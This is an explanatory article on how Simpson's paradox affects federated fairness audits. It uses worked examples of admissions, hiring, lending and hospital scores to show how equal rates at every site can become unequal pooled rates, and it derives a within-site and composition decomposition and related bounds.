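# Simpson's Paradox in Federated Fairness Audits: Equal Rates at Every Site, Unequal Rates in the Pool

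## Auditing fairness when the data stay at separate sites

A fairness audit checks how a decision process treats different groups, usually by comparing how often each group gets the favourable decision. When the data come from several organisations, the result can depend on whether the auditor compares the groups within each organisation or across all of them. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* with a college of two departments. One department admits 20% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants, and the other admits 80% of each. The college as a whole admits 26% of women and 74% of men, because most women applied to the strict department and most men to the lenient one.

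An auditor would report no gap from the departmental rates alone but a very large one from the college totals alone, even though both come from the same admissions records. Readers therefore need to know which calculation produced an audit's headline figure.

Statisticians class such cases as Simpson's paradox. Strictly, the paradox is a reversal in which one group does better than the other in every department but worse in the combined figures. The college is a milder case because neither department favours either group, but the arithmetic is the same.

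A college registrar can run both calculations in an afternoon, because the files of both departments sit in one office. Nobody has that view when a group of hospitals uses the same triage tool, or when several banks use the same credit score. Each of them is a *site*: one organisation or location that keeps its own records and does not share them. (Technical papers also say "client" or "silo".)

### Why the records stay put

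Part of the obstacle is legal. An audit by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, puts ethnicity and sexual orientation among the special categories of data that organisations may not process by default. Consent can lift the ban, but *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that job seekers cannot give it freely because employers have so much power over them. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine them for bias. Article 10(5) of the Act therefore allows providers, as an exception, to process sensitive data to detect bias, provided they use state-of-the-art security and privacy protection.

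Trade secrecy is another reason. Banks may be glad to learn whether their shared credit model disadvantages women, but they don't want to show one another their customer files. Cost is also a reason, since moving large datasets is expensive and the owner of a commercial model charges for every query used to test it.

Engineers developed *federated learning* to get around the same obstacle when training models on such records. A central server sends the current model to the sites. Each site trains it for a few steps on its own records and sends back the updated parameters, the numbers that define the model. The server averages these into a new model, often giving larger sites more weight, and the cycle repeats until the model performs well enough. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning Using Partial Information Decomposition*, give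 the example of several banks that train a loan model together without exchanging data. Much of the theory on site and pooled fairness comes from this field, but the audit problem does not depend on how the model was trained and is the same for a score that one vendor sells to fifty hospitals.

*FedCFA* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term Simpson's paradox for a different problem. The training images at each site contain a misleading correlation (cats are pale and dogs are dark), and the averaged model learns to tell the animals apart by colour.

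### What a federated audit involves

In a *federated audit*, as in federated learning, sites send summaries and keep the individual records, but the aim is to check a model instead of building one. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, need only four numbers from each participant: how many people in each of two groups it put through the model, and how many in each group received a positive decision. A hospital might report 200 women, 30 of them referred to a specialist, and 150 men, 24 of them referred. Such a *count summary* reveals the hospital's two referral rates (15% and 16%) and nothing about any one patient, at least when the numbers are this large.

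Each site counts its own records, and a server adds up the counts. The auditor, which can be a consulting firm, a state agency or a group of users, chooses the groups, the measure and the tolerance, and issues the verdict. A regulator decides whether an audit is required, as it is for automated hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144. Readers, such as job applicants, journalists or a hospital's purchasing manager, see only what the auditor publishes. In practice these roles overlap. Biswas and colleagues use no server, because organisations in different jurisdictions may not agree on one they all trust, and someone who compromised the server could control the result. Instead, the participants send counts to one another, and each participant is an auditor.

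*FedCF* (2025) describes an audit of a conformal predictor, a model that outputs a set of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated frequency. The audit checks whether the sets contain the right answer about equally often for each group. Each site computes the values needed, the server combines them, and the model passes if the gap between groups is below the regulator's threshold. Sites can choose not to take part, so the guarantee covers only the mixture of people at participating sites, and a model could pass even if most of the unfairness is at the others. An auditor can also apply the same procedure to one site's values to assess that site alone.

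When even summaries are too sensitive to share, several parties can use *multi-party computation* to calculate a joint figure without seeing each other's inputs. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure wage gaps by gender and race without requiring participants to reveal their figures. He et al. describe a version for hiring. A trusted third party takes an applicant's sensitive attribute, coded as a number $x$, and draws a random number $r$. It keeps one of the two values $x + r$ and $x - r$ and gives the other to the employer. The average of the two is $x$, but the employer's value alone reveals nothing about $x$. The software computes each group's hiring rate from the masked values. Applicants still have to trust the third party, because it handles the attribute when it creates the two values. He et al. surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about such schemes and found that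 they trusted research centres more than commercial companies.

These methods would be unnecessary if each site could check itself reliably using only its own data. Biswas and colleagues tested this by dividing a public collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. They had a language model flag toxic comments, then computed the gap between two groups' flagging rates from each auditor's share. When all the auditors held a similar mix of comments, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gaps were 0.14 apart. When the mixes differed strongly, the percentiles were 1.81 apart, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1, and many auditors saw a gap in the wrong direction. The researchers made the split uneven on purpose, and real sites may well differ less. Still, an auditor that saw only its own gap could not tell whether it came from the model or from its particular mix of comments.

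### Three measures and a rule of thumb

The auditor has to define equal treatment before counting anything. Most research on federated audits uses one of three definitions.

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires every group to have the same *selection rate*, which is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. A bank that approves 30 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men satisfies it because both rates are 30%.

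*Equal opportunity* requires equal selection rates among the qualified members of each group. If 50 women and 80 men would repay a loan, and the bank approves 40 of those women and 64 of those men, both rates are 80%.

*Calibration* requires a score to mean the same for each group. If 60% of women who score 7 out of 10 repay, 60% of men who score 7 must too. For a yes-or-no decision, Wang and colleagues compare the share of approved people in each group who are qualified.

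Demographic parity requires only the decisions, which is why Biswas and colleagues chose it. The other two measures also require data on who was qualified, and a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. The definitions can also conflict. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly and approved exactly the applicants who would repay would satisfy equal opportunity and calibration, but it would violate demographic parity whenever one group had a higher repayment rate than the other.

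Real rates almost never match exactly, so auditors allow a tolerance. Biswas and colleagues count a model as fair if the difference between the two rates lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Whoever commissions the audit picks $\tau$. If $\tau$ is five percentage points, a model with rates of 30% and 34% passes, but one with rates of 30% and 36% fails.

US employment practice compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates, whereas these papers use the difference between rates. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued jointly with four other federal bodies, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of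 American Indian applicants. The impact ratios of the last three groups are 85%, 80% and 75%. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 80% normally indicates adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate that works against a group. Only the ratio for American Indian applicants is below 80%. The agencies called this a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies and said that it was not a legal definition.

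The ratio of two rates can give a different impression from the difference between them. Rates of 3% and 6% are three points apart, but their ratio is 50%, which fails the four-fifths test badly. Rates of 90% and 96% are six points apart, but they pass with a ratio of 94%. In the college example the two measures agree, with a ratio of 100% in each department and 35% in the combined figures.

Under the regulation that contains the rule (EEOC, 2024), a difference too small to fail the test can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, while a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Although the rule was written with single employers in mind, the regulation leaves some room for pooling. When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at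 what happened when others used the same procedure in similar circumstances.

In July 2026, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* reported that the commission planned to rescind the interpretive guidelines that contain the rule, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII, the statute that prohibits employment discrimination, and the commission says it would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

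### Notation, and three kinds of equality

There are $K$ sites, numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$, and two groups, $a$ and $b$. The rate of group $a$ at site $k$ is $r_{k,a}$. The *site share* $w_{k,a}$ is the fraction of group $a$'s members who are at site $k$, so each group's shares add up to 1. In the college, the strict department has a share of 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, and a rate of 0.2 for both.

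The *site gap* is $r_{k,a} - r_{k,b}$, and *site parity* means that this gap is zero, or within the tolerance, at every site. The pooled rate $r_a$ is the fraction of all members of group $a$, across all sites, who received the favourable decision. The *pooled gap* is $r_a - r_b$. The same symbols apply to equal opportunity if the auditor counts only qualified people in both the rates and the shares.

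With several sites and two groups, an auditor might want any of three kinds of equality. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025) give an example of each in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*. Companies that jointly train a tool for ranking job applicants may want to rule out racial discrimination at each company, which requires equality between groups at every site (local group fairness). Banks that share a credit model may want to rule out gender discrimination across the whole population, which requires equality between groups in the pool (global group fairness). Software that grades photographs on many mobile phones may have to give high marks to a similar share of pictures on every phone, or some owners will be unhappy with it. This is equality between sites (client fairness), and it involves no demographic groups.

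Having one of the three kinds of equality does not guarantee either of the others. The college has equality between groups in each department but lacks the other two kinds. Hamman and Dutta give a more extreme example with two lenders, where 90% of applicants are women at the first and 90% are men at the second. If the model rejects everyone at the first and approves everyone at the second, men and women have the same approval rate at each lender. But if both lenders have the same number of applicants, 10% of women and 90% of men get a loan overall.

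*Simpson's Paradox in Federated Fairness Audits* also gives an example of the opposite case. Men and women are spread evenly over two lenders, and the model approves only the men at one and only the women at the other. Half of all men and half of all women get a loan, so the pooled gap is zero. Both lenders approve half of their applicants, so their overall approval rates are equal too. Within each lender, however, the gap between men and women is 100 percentage points.

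If each site has the same rate for both groups, and all sites have the same overall rate, then both groups have that rate everywhere and the pooled gap is zero. Under exact site parity, a pooled gap can therefore appear only when overall rates differ between sites.

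## How equal rates at every site become unequal rates in the pool

Different overall rates at the sites are not enough to open a pooled gap. The two groups must also be spread differently over the sites. The admissions example from Wang and colleagues is small enough to follow applicant by applicant, with each department as a site:

| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
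|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| College | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

The college admits 26 women (18 through A and 8 through B) and 74 men (2 through A and 72 through B).

Dividing by the 100 applicants in each group turns the counts into shares and rates:

$$\text{women: } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$$

$$\text{men: } 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$$

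Both lines contain the same two admission rates, and only the weights differ. The same pattern holds for any number of sites. A group's pooled rate is the average of its site rates, weighted by the group's own site shares:

$$r_a = \sum_k w_{k,a}\, r_{k,a}$$

A group's pooled rate therefore always lies between its lowest and highest site rates, but the pooled gap can fall outside the range of the site gaps. With women as group $a$ and men as group $b$, both of the college's site gaps are zero, but its pooled gap is −48 percentage points. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, remarks that students expect an association in mixed data to be a weighted average of the associations in the parts. That expectation is correct for gaps between rates if both groups have the same site shares.

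### Splitting the pooled gap in two

An auditor who finds a large pooled gap can use a method from demography to calculate how much of it arose inside the sites. In 1955, the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into parts, showing, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different ages. In an audit, sites take the place of age groups. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate the formula and show that it is a special case of the regression method economists use to study wage gaps.

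The derivation starts with a single site. Group $a$'s members there contribute $w_{k,a} r_{k,a}$ to their group's pooled rate, and group $b$'s members contribute $w_{k,b} r_{k,b}$ to theirs. The difference between the two products is

$$w_{k,a} r_{k,a} - w_{k,b} r_{k,b} = \frac{w_{k,a}+w_{k,b}}{2}\,(r_{k,a}-r_{k,b}) + (w_{k,a}-w_{k,b})\,\frac{r_{k,a}+r_{k,b}}{2}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms (one group's share times the other group's rate) cancel. Let $\bar w_k$ be the mean of the two groups' shares at site $k$, and $\bar r_k$ the mean of their rates there. Adding up over the sites gives the pooled gap:

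$$r_a - r_b = \underbrace{\sum_k \bar w_k\,(r_{k,a}-r_{k,b})}_{\text{within-site part}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{k,a}-w_{k,b})\,\bar r_k}_{\text{composition part}}$$

The *within-site part* is an average of the site gaps. The *composition part* arises when the groups are distributed differently across sites that have different rates. In the college, the within-site part is zero and the composition part is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = -0.48$, which is the whole gap.

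The two parts add up exactly to the pooled gap. The formula requires only shares and rates, which can be computed from summary counts. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that a researcher can therefore apply it without individual records, for instance when privacy rules restrict access to them.

The formula requires a choice of weights, however. Suppose department A had admitted 3 of its 10 men instead of 2, so that women there trailed by 10 points. The pooled gap becomes −49 points. Weighting the site gaps by mean shares gives a within-site part of −5 points and a composition part of −44. Because 90% of women are at A, weighting by the women's shares gives −9 and −40, while weighting by the men's shares gives −1 and −48. Kitagawa also described a three-part version, which puts the amount that depends on this choice in a separate interaction term. With the men's shares and rates as the baseline,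 the site gaps contribute −1 point, composition −40 and the interaction −8.

Taking the mean treats the two groups alike, but it is a convention, so two auditors with the same counts could publish different within-site parts without either making a mistake. The choice makes no difference when all sites have the same gap.

The composition part also doesn't show an auditor why the groups are spread differently across sites. It could arise because an employer steered women's applications towards its strictest branch, or because women preferred that branch for being closer to home.

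### When parity survives pooling

Under exact site parity, both groups have the same rate $r_k$ at site $k$. The within-site part disappears, leaving

$$r_a - r_b = \sum_k (w_{k,a}-w_{k,b})\,r_k$$

The pooled gap is zero if the groups have equal site shares, because every term is then zero. It is also zero if all sites have the same rate, as described earlier, because the terms then add up to zero.

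With two sites, the pooled gap is zero only if at least one of these conditions holds. Each group's shares add up to 1, so the share differences at the two sites are equal and opposite. The pooled gap is therefore $(w_{1,a}-w_{1,b})(r_1-r_2)$, which is zero only when $w_{1,a}=w_{1,b}$ or $r_1=r_2$.

With three or more sites, the terms can also cancel. Suppose three clinics refer 20%, 50% and 80% of their patients to a specialist, with the same rate for women and men at each clinic. Of the women, 40% attend the first clinic, 20% the second and 40% the third. Of the men, 20% attend the first, 60% the second and 20% the third. The pooled referral rate is 50% for both groups, even though the clinics' rates differ widely and women and men are distributed differently across them. This equality depends on the particular numbers. If the second clinic's rate rose to 60% for everyone, the pooled rate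 would be 52% for women and 56% for men.

Under site parity, the size of the pooled gap also has a simple limit that depends on the *dissimilarity index* $D$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' site shares. The index is 0 when both groups have the same spread across sites and 1 when they never share a site. It is also the fraction of one group that would have to change sites to match the other group's spread. In the college, $D$ is 0.8 because 80 of the 100 women would have to move from A to B.

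To prove the limit, write $d_k$ for the share difference $w_{k,a}-w_{k,b}$. These differences add up to zero, so the positive ones have the same total size as the negative ones, and that size is $D$. The sum $\sum_k d_k r_k$ would be largest if all the positive differences were at sites with the highest rate, $r_{\max}$, and all the negative ones at sites with the lowest rate, $r_{\min}$. It therefore cannot exceed $D\,r_{\max} - D\,r_{\min}$. Exchanging the groups gives the same limit in the other direction, so

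$$|r_a - r_b| \le D\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

In the college, the range of site rates is 0.60 and the index is 0.80. Their product, which is the limit on the gap, is 0.48, the same as the size of the gap. The two are always equal with two sites, as the product formula above shows, but with more sites the gap can be much smaller than the limit. For the three clinics, the limit is $0.4 \times 0.6$, or 24 points, and the gap is zero.

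Under site parity, the pooled gap can therefore be large only if rates vary widely between sites and the groups are well separated across them. If site rates run only from 10% to 15%, the gap cannot exceed five points, however separated the groups are. If site rates run from 20% to 80% but $D$ is only 0.1, the gap cannot exceed six points. With rates of 0% and 100% and near-complete separation, the gap comes close to 100 points, which is why Wang and colleagues can prove that site parity is compatible with a pooled gap of almost any size.

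If every site gap is at most the auditor's tolerance $\tau$, so is the within-site part, because it is an average of site gaps. The composition part is at most $D$ times the range of the mean rates $\bar r_k$, by the same argument as before with $\bar r_k$ in place of $r_k$. The pooled gap is therefore at most $\tau$ plus that amount. With a tolerance of five points, an index $D$ of 0.1 and mean rates from 20% to 80%, every site could pass while the pooled gap reached 11 points.

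The limit applies to the difference between rates and does little to constrain the impact ratio when selection rates are low. Suppose one lender approves 2% of its applicants and another approves 4%, each at the same rate for women and men, and 95% of women apply to the first while 95% of men apply to the second. The pooled rates are 2.1% for women and 3.9% for men. The gap is less than two points, but the impact ratio is 54%, far below the four-fifths threshold.

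### A strict reversal

Two employers could produce a strict reversal with these figures:

| Employer | Women applying | Women hired | Men applying | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 198 (22%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| B | 100 | 82 (82%) | 900 | 720 (80%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 1,000 | 740 (74%) |

Women lead by two points at each employer but trail by 46 points in the pool. The within-site part is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ points in women's favour. The mean rates are 21% at A and 81% at B, so the composition part is $0.8 \times 21 - 0.8 \times 81 = -48$ points, and the two parts sum to −46.

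Composition has the same effect here as in the college. The only difference is that women now have a small lead at each site, but the composition part outweighs it. Raising that lead could not close the pooled gap, because women would need a lead of 48 points at both employers to match men's pooled rate. Employer B hires 80% of male applicants, so women's lead there cannot exceed 20 points.

The separation in this example is extreme, but a much smaller one can also cause a reversal. If the four hiring rates stay the same but 52% of women and 48% of men apply to A, women's pooled rate is 50.8% and men's is 51.2%, so a dissimilarity index of 0.04 is enough to reverse the comparison. In general, when women have the same lead at both of two sites and are over-represented at the stricter one, the pooled gap changes sign once $D$ times the difference between the sites' mean rates exceeds that lead.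 A small site gap is therefore weak evidence about the direction of the pooled gap, though the reversal may also be tiny.

Some sets of site rates cannot produce a reversal. If women's lowest site rate is above men's highest, women must also have the higher pooled rate, because each group's pooled rate lies within the range of its site rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives this condition and a converse due to the statistician Yashaswini Mittal, which is that whenever the two ranges overlap, some group sizes will produce a reversal from the same site rates. An auditor who receives the rates but not the group sizes can therefore rule out a reversal only when the ranges don't overlap.

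### Site gaps that cancel in the pool

Pooling can hide unequal rates even when they are less extreme than those of the two lenders, one of which approved only men and the other only women. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 500 women and 500 men. Employer A hires 150 of the women (30%) and 200 of the men (40%). Employer B hires 350 of the women (70%) and 300 of the men (60%). Together they hire 500 of the 1,000 women and 500 of the 1,000 men, or 50% of each.

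The pooled gap is zero, and so are both of its parts. The composition part is zero because the groups have equal site shares, and the within-site part is zero because it averages a gap of −10 points at A with one of +10 points at B. A within-site part of zero therefore does not prove parity at each site, and the disparities are visible only in the separate site gaps. Statisticians already considered this danger well known by the middle of the last century. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, cites an example from a standard textbook by Maurice Kendall in which a positive association in one half of the data and a negative one in the other combine to look like independence.

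Pooling can also hide site gaps that all point the same way, and here the split does help. Suppose employer A hires 80 of 400 women (20%) and 180 of 600 men (30%), while employer B hires 420 of 600 women (70%) and 320 of 400 men (80%). Women trail by 10 points at each employer, yet both groups have a pooled rate of 50%. The within-site part is −10 points, and the composition part is +10 because a larger share of women than men applied to employer B, which has the higher hiring rates. An auditor who published only the pooled gap would clear both employers.

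### From Yule to Good and Mittal

According to Pearl, Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899, Udny Yule in 1903 and Edward Simpson in 1951 described associations that vanish or appear when records are combined. Pearl credits Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel with first noting, in 1934, that an association can also change sign.

In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, Yule considered a trait that sons do not inherit from their fathers, nor daughters from their mothers. Half of fathers and sons have it, but only 10% of mothers and daughters do. Mixing the father–son and mother–daughter records in equal numbers makes the trait look inherited. Among children of parents with the trait, 43% have it, compared with 30% of all children. The parents with the trait are mostly fathers, so their children in these records are mostly sons, who are more likely to have it. The arithmetic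 is the same as in the college example, with the two kinds of record in place of departments.

Yule derived a formula for the size of the illusory association. It contains a product of two terms, one for each attribute's link to the dividing variable. The association therefore disappears only if one of the links is absent, which is the two-site condition above in older notation. Yule also saw that cancellation was possible with more than two records. Adding father–daughter and mother–son records creates an opposite association that cancels the first. Yule did not show the arithmetic, but in the four records combined, 30% of parents and 30% of children have the trait, and both have it in 9% of pairs, as independence requires.

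Yule advised treating the same proportion of men and women in medical trials. If doctors gave a new antitoxin mostly to men, and women died more often from the disease, the drug would appear to work even if it did nothing. The equivalent in an audit would be to have the same ratio of women to men at every site. Unlike an experimenter, an auditor can't arrange this, because the auditor doesn't control who applies.

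Simpson's paper contains no strict reversal either. In its medical example, 8 of 13 treated men survive (62%) and 4 of 7 untreated men (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%) and 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). The treated survival rate is about four points higher for each sex, but in the combined table exactly half of each treatment group survives. Kitagawa's formula gives +4.4 points within the sexes and −4.4 points for composition, since two-thirds of the treated patients were women, who had the lower survival rates. Simpson used the same counts for a pack of 52 playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied, and thought the combined table gave the sensible answer in that case, so a reader could not choose between the tables from the counts alone.

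In 1972 the mathematician Colin Blyth named "Simpson's paradox" and defined it as a reversal in which one group's rate is at least as high as the other's both with and without some condition, yet lower overall. He also worked out how extreme the inequalities can become.

Pearl argues that people are surprised because they apply a rule that is valid in a different setting. If an action makes a good outcome more likely in every subpopulation and does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes, it must make that outcome more likely in the whole population. Giving everyone a drug meets this condition, but comparing women with men across employers does not, because the two groups are already distributed differently among the employers.

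Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, widened the definition to an *amalgamation paradox*, which covers every case in which the combined measure lies outside the range of the separate ones, whether or not its sign changes. They also asked which sampling designs prevent it. If the ratio of women to men is the same at every site, the groups have equal site shares, so the composition part is zero and the pooled gap is an average of the site gaps, which must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. Nehmiz (2016) notes in *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox* that random assignment achieves this balance in sufficiently large trials.

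The result depends on how one measures the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equal site shares preserve differences and ratios of rates but not the odds ratio, a common measure in medical research. The odds are the chance of a favourable decision divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. Suppose two equally large sites each have as many women as men. One selects 90% of women and 80% of men, and the other selects 20% of women and 10% of men. The difference is 10 points both at each site and in the pool, but the odds ratio falls from 2.25 at each site to 1.49 in the pool.

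Equal overall selection rates at all sites also rule out a reversal, but they protect less than equal site shares do. Suppose site A selects 468 of 900 women (52%) and 32 of 100 men (32%), while site B selects 68 of 100 women (68%) and 432 of 900 men (48%). Each site selects half its applicants, and women lead by 20 points at both. In the pool, women lead 53.6% to 46.4%, a gap of only 7.2 points.

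### How common reversals are

Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman calculated in 2009 how often a reversal would occur by chance. In the set-up Nehmiz describes, two groups, two sites and two outcomes make a table of eight cells, whose proportions add up to 1. If every possible set of proportions is equally likely, exactly one table in 60 shows a reversal. The gaps at the two sites have the same direction in half of all tables, so among those the chance is one in 30. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability also stayed below 3% under a second assumption that makes lopsided tables more likely.

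These figures describe random numbers, and real sites are not drawn at random. Separation between groups and differences between sites often have a common cause, such as the neighbourhood a hospital serves. Strict reversals also occur in real records. Nehmiz's example compares two kinds of kidney stone surgery. Open surgery succeeded more often than the less invasive method for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It succeeded less often overall (78% against 83%) because surgeons used it mainly for large stones. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Italy had a higher overall case fatality rate than China but a lower one in every age group.

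The condition for a strict reversal also becomes harder to meet as the number of sites grows, because the gap at every site has to point the same way. If each of 20 sites were equally likely to favour either group, independently of the others, all 20 would agree about twice in a million audits. Sites that use the same model will agree more often than that.

Random tables of the kind Pavlides and Perlman studied almost never have exact parity at every site, so the one-in-60 figure excludes cases like the college. It also excludes cases of near parity, which an auditor is more likely to meet. If women led by one point in department A and trailed by one point in department B, the site gaps would have opposite signs, so the case would not count as a reversal. Both departments would pass with a five-point tolerance, but women would still trail by 47 points across the college.

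## What is proved about site and pooled parity, measure by measure

The examples so far compare selection rates, but the same arithmetic applies to any measure that divides one count of people by another. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration all have this form. They differ in whom the auditor counts:

| Measure | People counted | Favourable cases among them | Does the model affect who they are? |
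|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone in the group | Those the model selects | No |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified members of the group | Those the model selects | No |
| Calibration | Members the model selects | Those who are qualified | Yes |

Let $n_{k,a}$ be the number of people from group $a$ whom the auditor counts at site $k$. A group's pooled rate is still the average of its site rates, weighted by its site shares, but the shares now refer to these people:

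$$w_{k,a} = \frac{n_{k,a}}{\sum_j n_{j,a}}$$

The split into a within-site part and a composition part therefore works for all three measures, and so does the limit based on the dissimilarity index, provided the auditor calculates the site shares from the people each measure counts. Neither works for a median or for the ranking measure AUC, because these depend on how people at different sites compare.

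### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among qualified applicants only. Suppose two banks each receive applications from 500 women and 500 men. At bank A, 100 of the women and 400 of the men would repay a loan. At bank B, 400 of the women and 100 of the men would. Among applicants who would repay, bank A approves 90% of both women and men, and bank B approves 60% of both. Together, the banks approve 330 of the 500 women who would repay (66%) and 420 of the 500 men who would (84%).

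The pooled gap of 18 points arises because 80% of the qualified men applied to bank A, but only 20% of the qualified women did. An auditor who looked only at where people applied would expect no pooled gap, because women and men apply to the two banks in equal proportions. The dissimilarity index is 0 for all applicants and 0.6 for qualified applicants, and multiplying 0.6 by the 30-point difference between the banks gives the 18-point gap.

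*Equalized odds* is a stricter measure that also requires equal selection rates among the unqualified. It requires two sets of site shares, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people, so pooling can keep selection rates equal among the qualified but not the unqualified, or vice versa. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) works out the corresponding weights for models that choose among more than two outcomes, such as several diagnoses.

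### Calibration

Suppose two hospitals each treat 2,000 women and 2,000 men. A score marks 900 women and 100 men as high risk at hospital A, and 100 women and 900 men at hospital B. The mark is correct for 80% of both the marked women and the marked men at A, and for 40% of both groups at B. In the pool, it is correct for 760 of 1,000 marked women (76%) and 440 of 1,000 marked men (44%).

The score is equally reliable for both groups within each hospital, and the hospitals treat the same mix of women and men. The pooled gap arises because high scores for women come mostly from A and high scores for men mostly from B. Here each hospital is weighted by its share of a group's high scorers, and that share depends on the model. If every patient stayed at the same hospital but B marked only 100 men as high risk instead of 900, and still got 40% of them right, the pooled figure for men would rise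 from 44% to 60%.

Calibration carries over to the pool if a score means the same at every site. If a high score is right for 60% of patients in both groups at both hospitals, it is right for 60% of each group in the pool, because any average of 60% and 60% is 60%. Likewise, if 30% of patients with a stated risk of 0.3 fall ill in each group at each hospital, then 30% of each group's patients with that score fall ill in the pool. A vendor that makes the score match its stated probabilities for each group at each hospital therefore also secures calibration in the pool. If the score is only equally wrong for women and men within each hospital, it may still be calibrated differently for them in the pool.

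### Impact ratios and odds ratios

When two groups have equal rates between 0 and 1, the difference is 0 and the ratio and odds ratio are both 1. The choice of measure matters when the rates differ. According to *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016), the overall difference or ratio is always a weighted average of the site-level ones in a setting equivalent to women and men being distributed across sites in the same proportions. For the difference, the weights are those proportions. For the ratio of women's rate to men's, the weights are each site's share of all the men selected.

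Pooling can hide a low ratio at a selective site. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 500 women and 500 men. Employer A hires 10% of the women and 20% of the men, a ratio of 50%. Employer B hires 72% and 80%, a ratio of 90%. Together they hire 41% of the women and 50% of the men, so the pooled ratio is 82% and passes the four-fifths test. Employer A fails the test badly, but it makes only 100 of the 500 male hires, so its ratio gets a weight of one-fifth in the pooled ratio.

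Pooling can change an odds ratio substantially even when the groups have equal site shares. If site A selects 90% of women and 50% of men, and an equally large site B with the same mix of groups selects 50% of women and 10% of men, the odds ratio is 9 at both sites but about 5.4 in the pool. No weighting of the sites could produce 5.4, because every weighted average of 9 and 9 is 9. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect* makes the same argument with a hypothetical drug trial in which the odds ratio is 3 for both men and women.

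*Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains the change geometrically. Each site is a point on a square chart, with men's rate on one axis and women's rate on the other. When men and women are split between the two sites in the same proportions, the point for the pool lies on the straight line between the sites' points. Points with the same difference between rates form a straight line, as do points with the same ratio, so pooling preserves a difference or ratio that both sites share. Points with the same odds ratio form a curve, so the pooled point lies off it, on the side nearer to equal rates.

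A later paper with the same main title, *Rothman diagrams* (2025), shows that the pattern holds for any number of sites. The shift is large only if the odds ratio is far from 1 and the sites' rates are far apart. If men's rates are 20% and 30% at two such sites and the odds ratio is 1.5 at both, the pooled odds ratio is still 1.49. This effect alone cannot make women appear disadvantaged when they are ahead at every site, because the curve never moves the pooled point past equality.

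Auditors often use logistic regression, which reports odds ratios. If the odds ratio for sex changes when an auditor adds site to the regression, the change may come from the groups' uneven spread across sites, the curvature of the logistic function, or both. Comparing differences between rates avoids this ambiguity.

### One target for every site

Calibration to a stated probability still holds after pooling because, if both groups have rate $c$ at every site, then both pooled rates are $\sum_k w_{k,a}\,c = c$, whatever the site shares. The same reasoning applies to all three measures. Site parity is weaker because it requires only $r_{k,a} = r_{k,b}$ and lets the common rate vary from site to site.

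Pooled parity is guaranteed for every possible pattern of site shares only if both groups have the same rate at every site. If nearly all of group $a$ were at site $i$ and nearly all of group $b$ at site $j$, the pooled gap would be close to $r_{i,a} - r_{j,b}$. This difference is zero for every pair of sites only if all the rates are equal.

Wang and colleagues state a related theorem about weighting whole sites, for example by counting one hospital twice as heavily as another. According to the theorem, the pooled gap is zero under every such weighting if and only if there is a constant $C$ with

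$$r_{k,a} = r_{k,b} = C \quad \text{for every site } k$$

The "if" half is correct, but the "only if" half misses a case. Suppose two departments each receive applications from 100 women and 100 men, and one admits 20% of each group while the other admits 80% of each. Women and men then have equal pooled rates however heavily either department counts, although the departments' rates differ. The proof assumes that every entry of a certain matrix must be zero, when opposite entries can also cancel. The correct condition is site parity together with

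$$(r_i - r_j)\,(n_{i,a}\,n_{j,b} - n_{j,a}\,n_{i,b}) = 0 \quad \text{for every pair of sites } i, j$$

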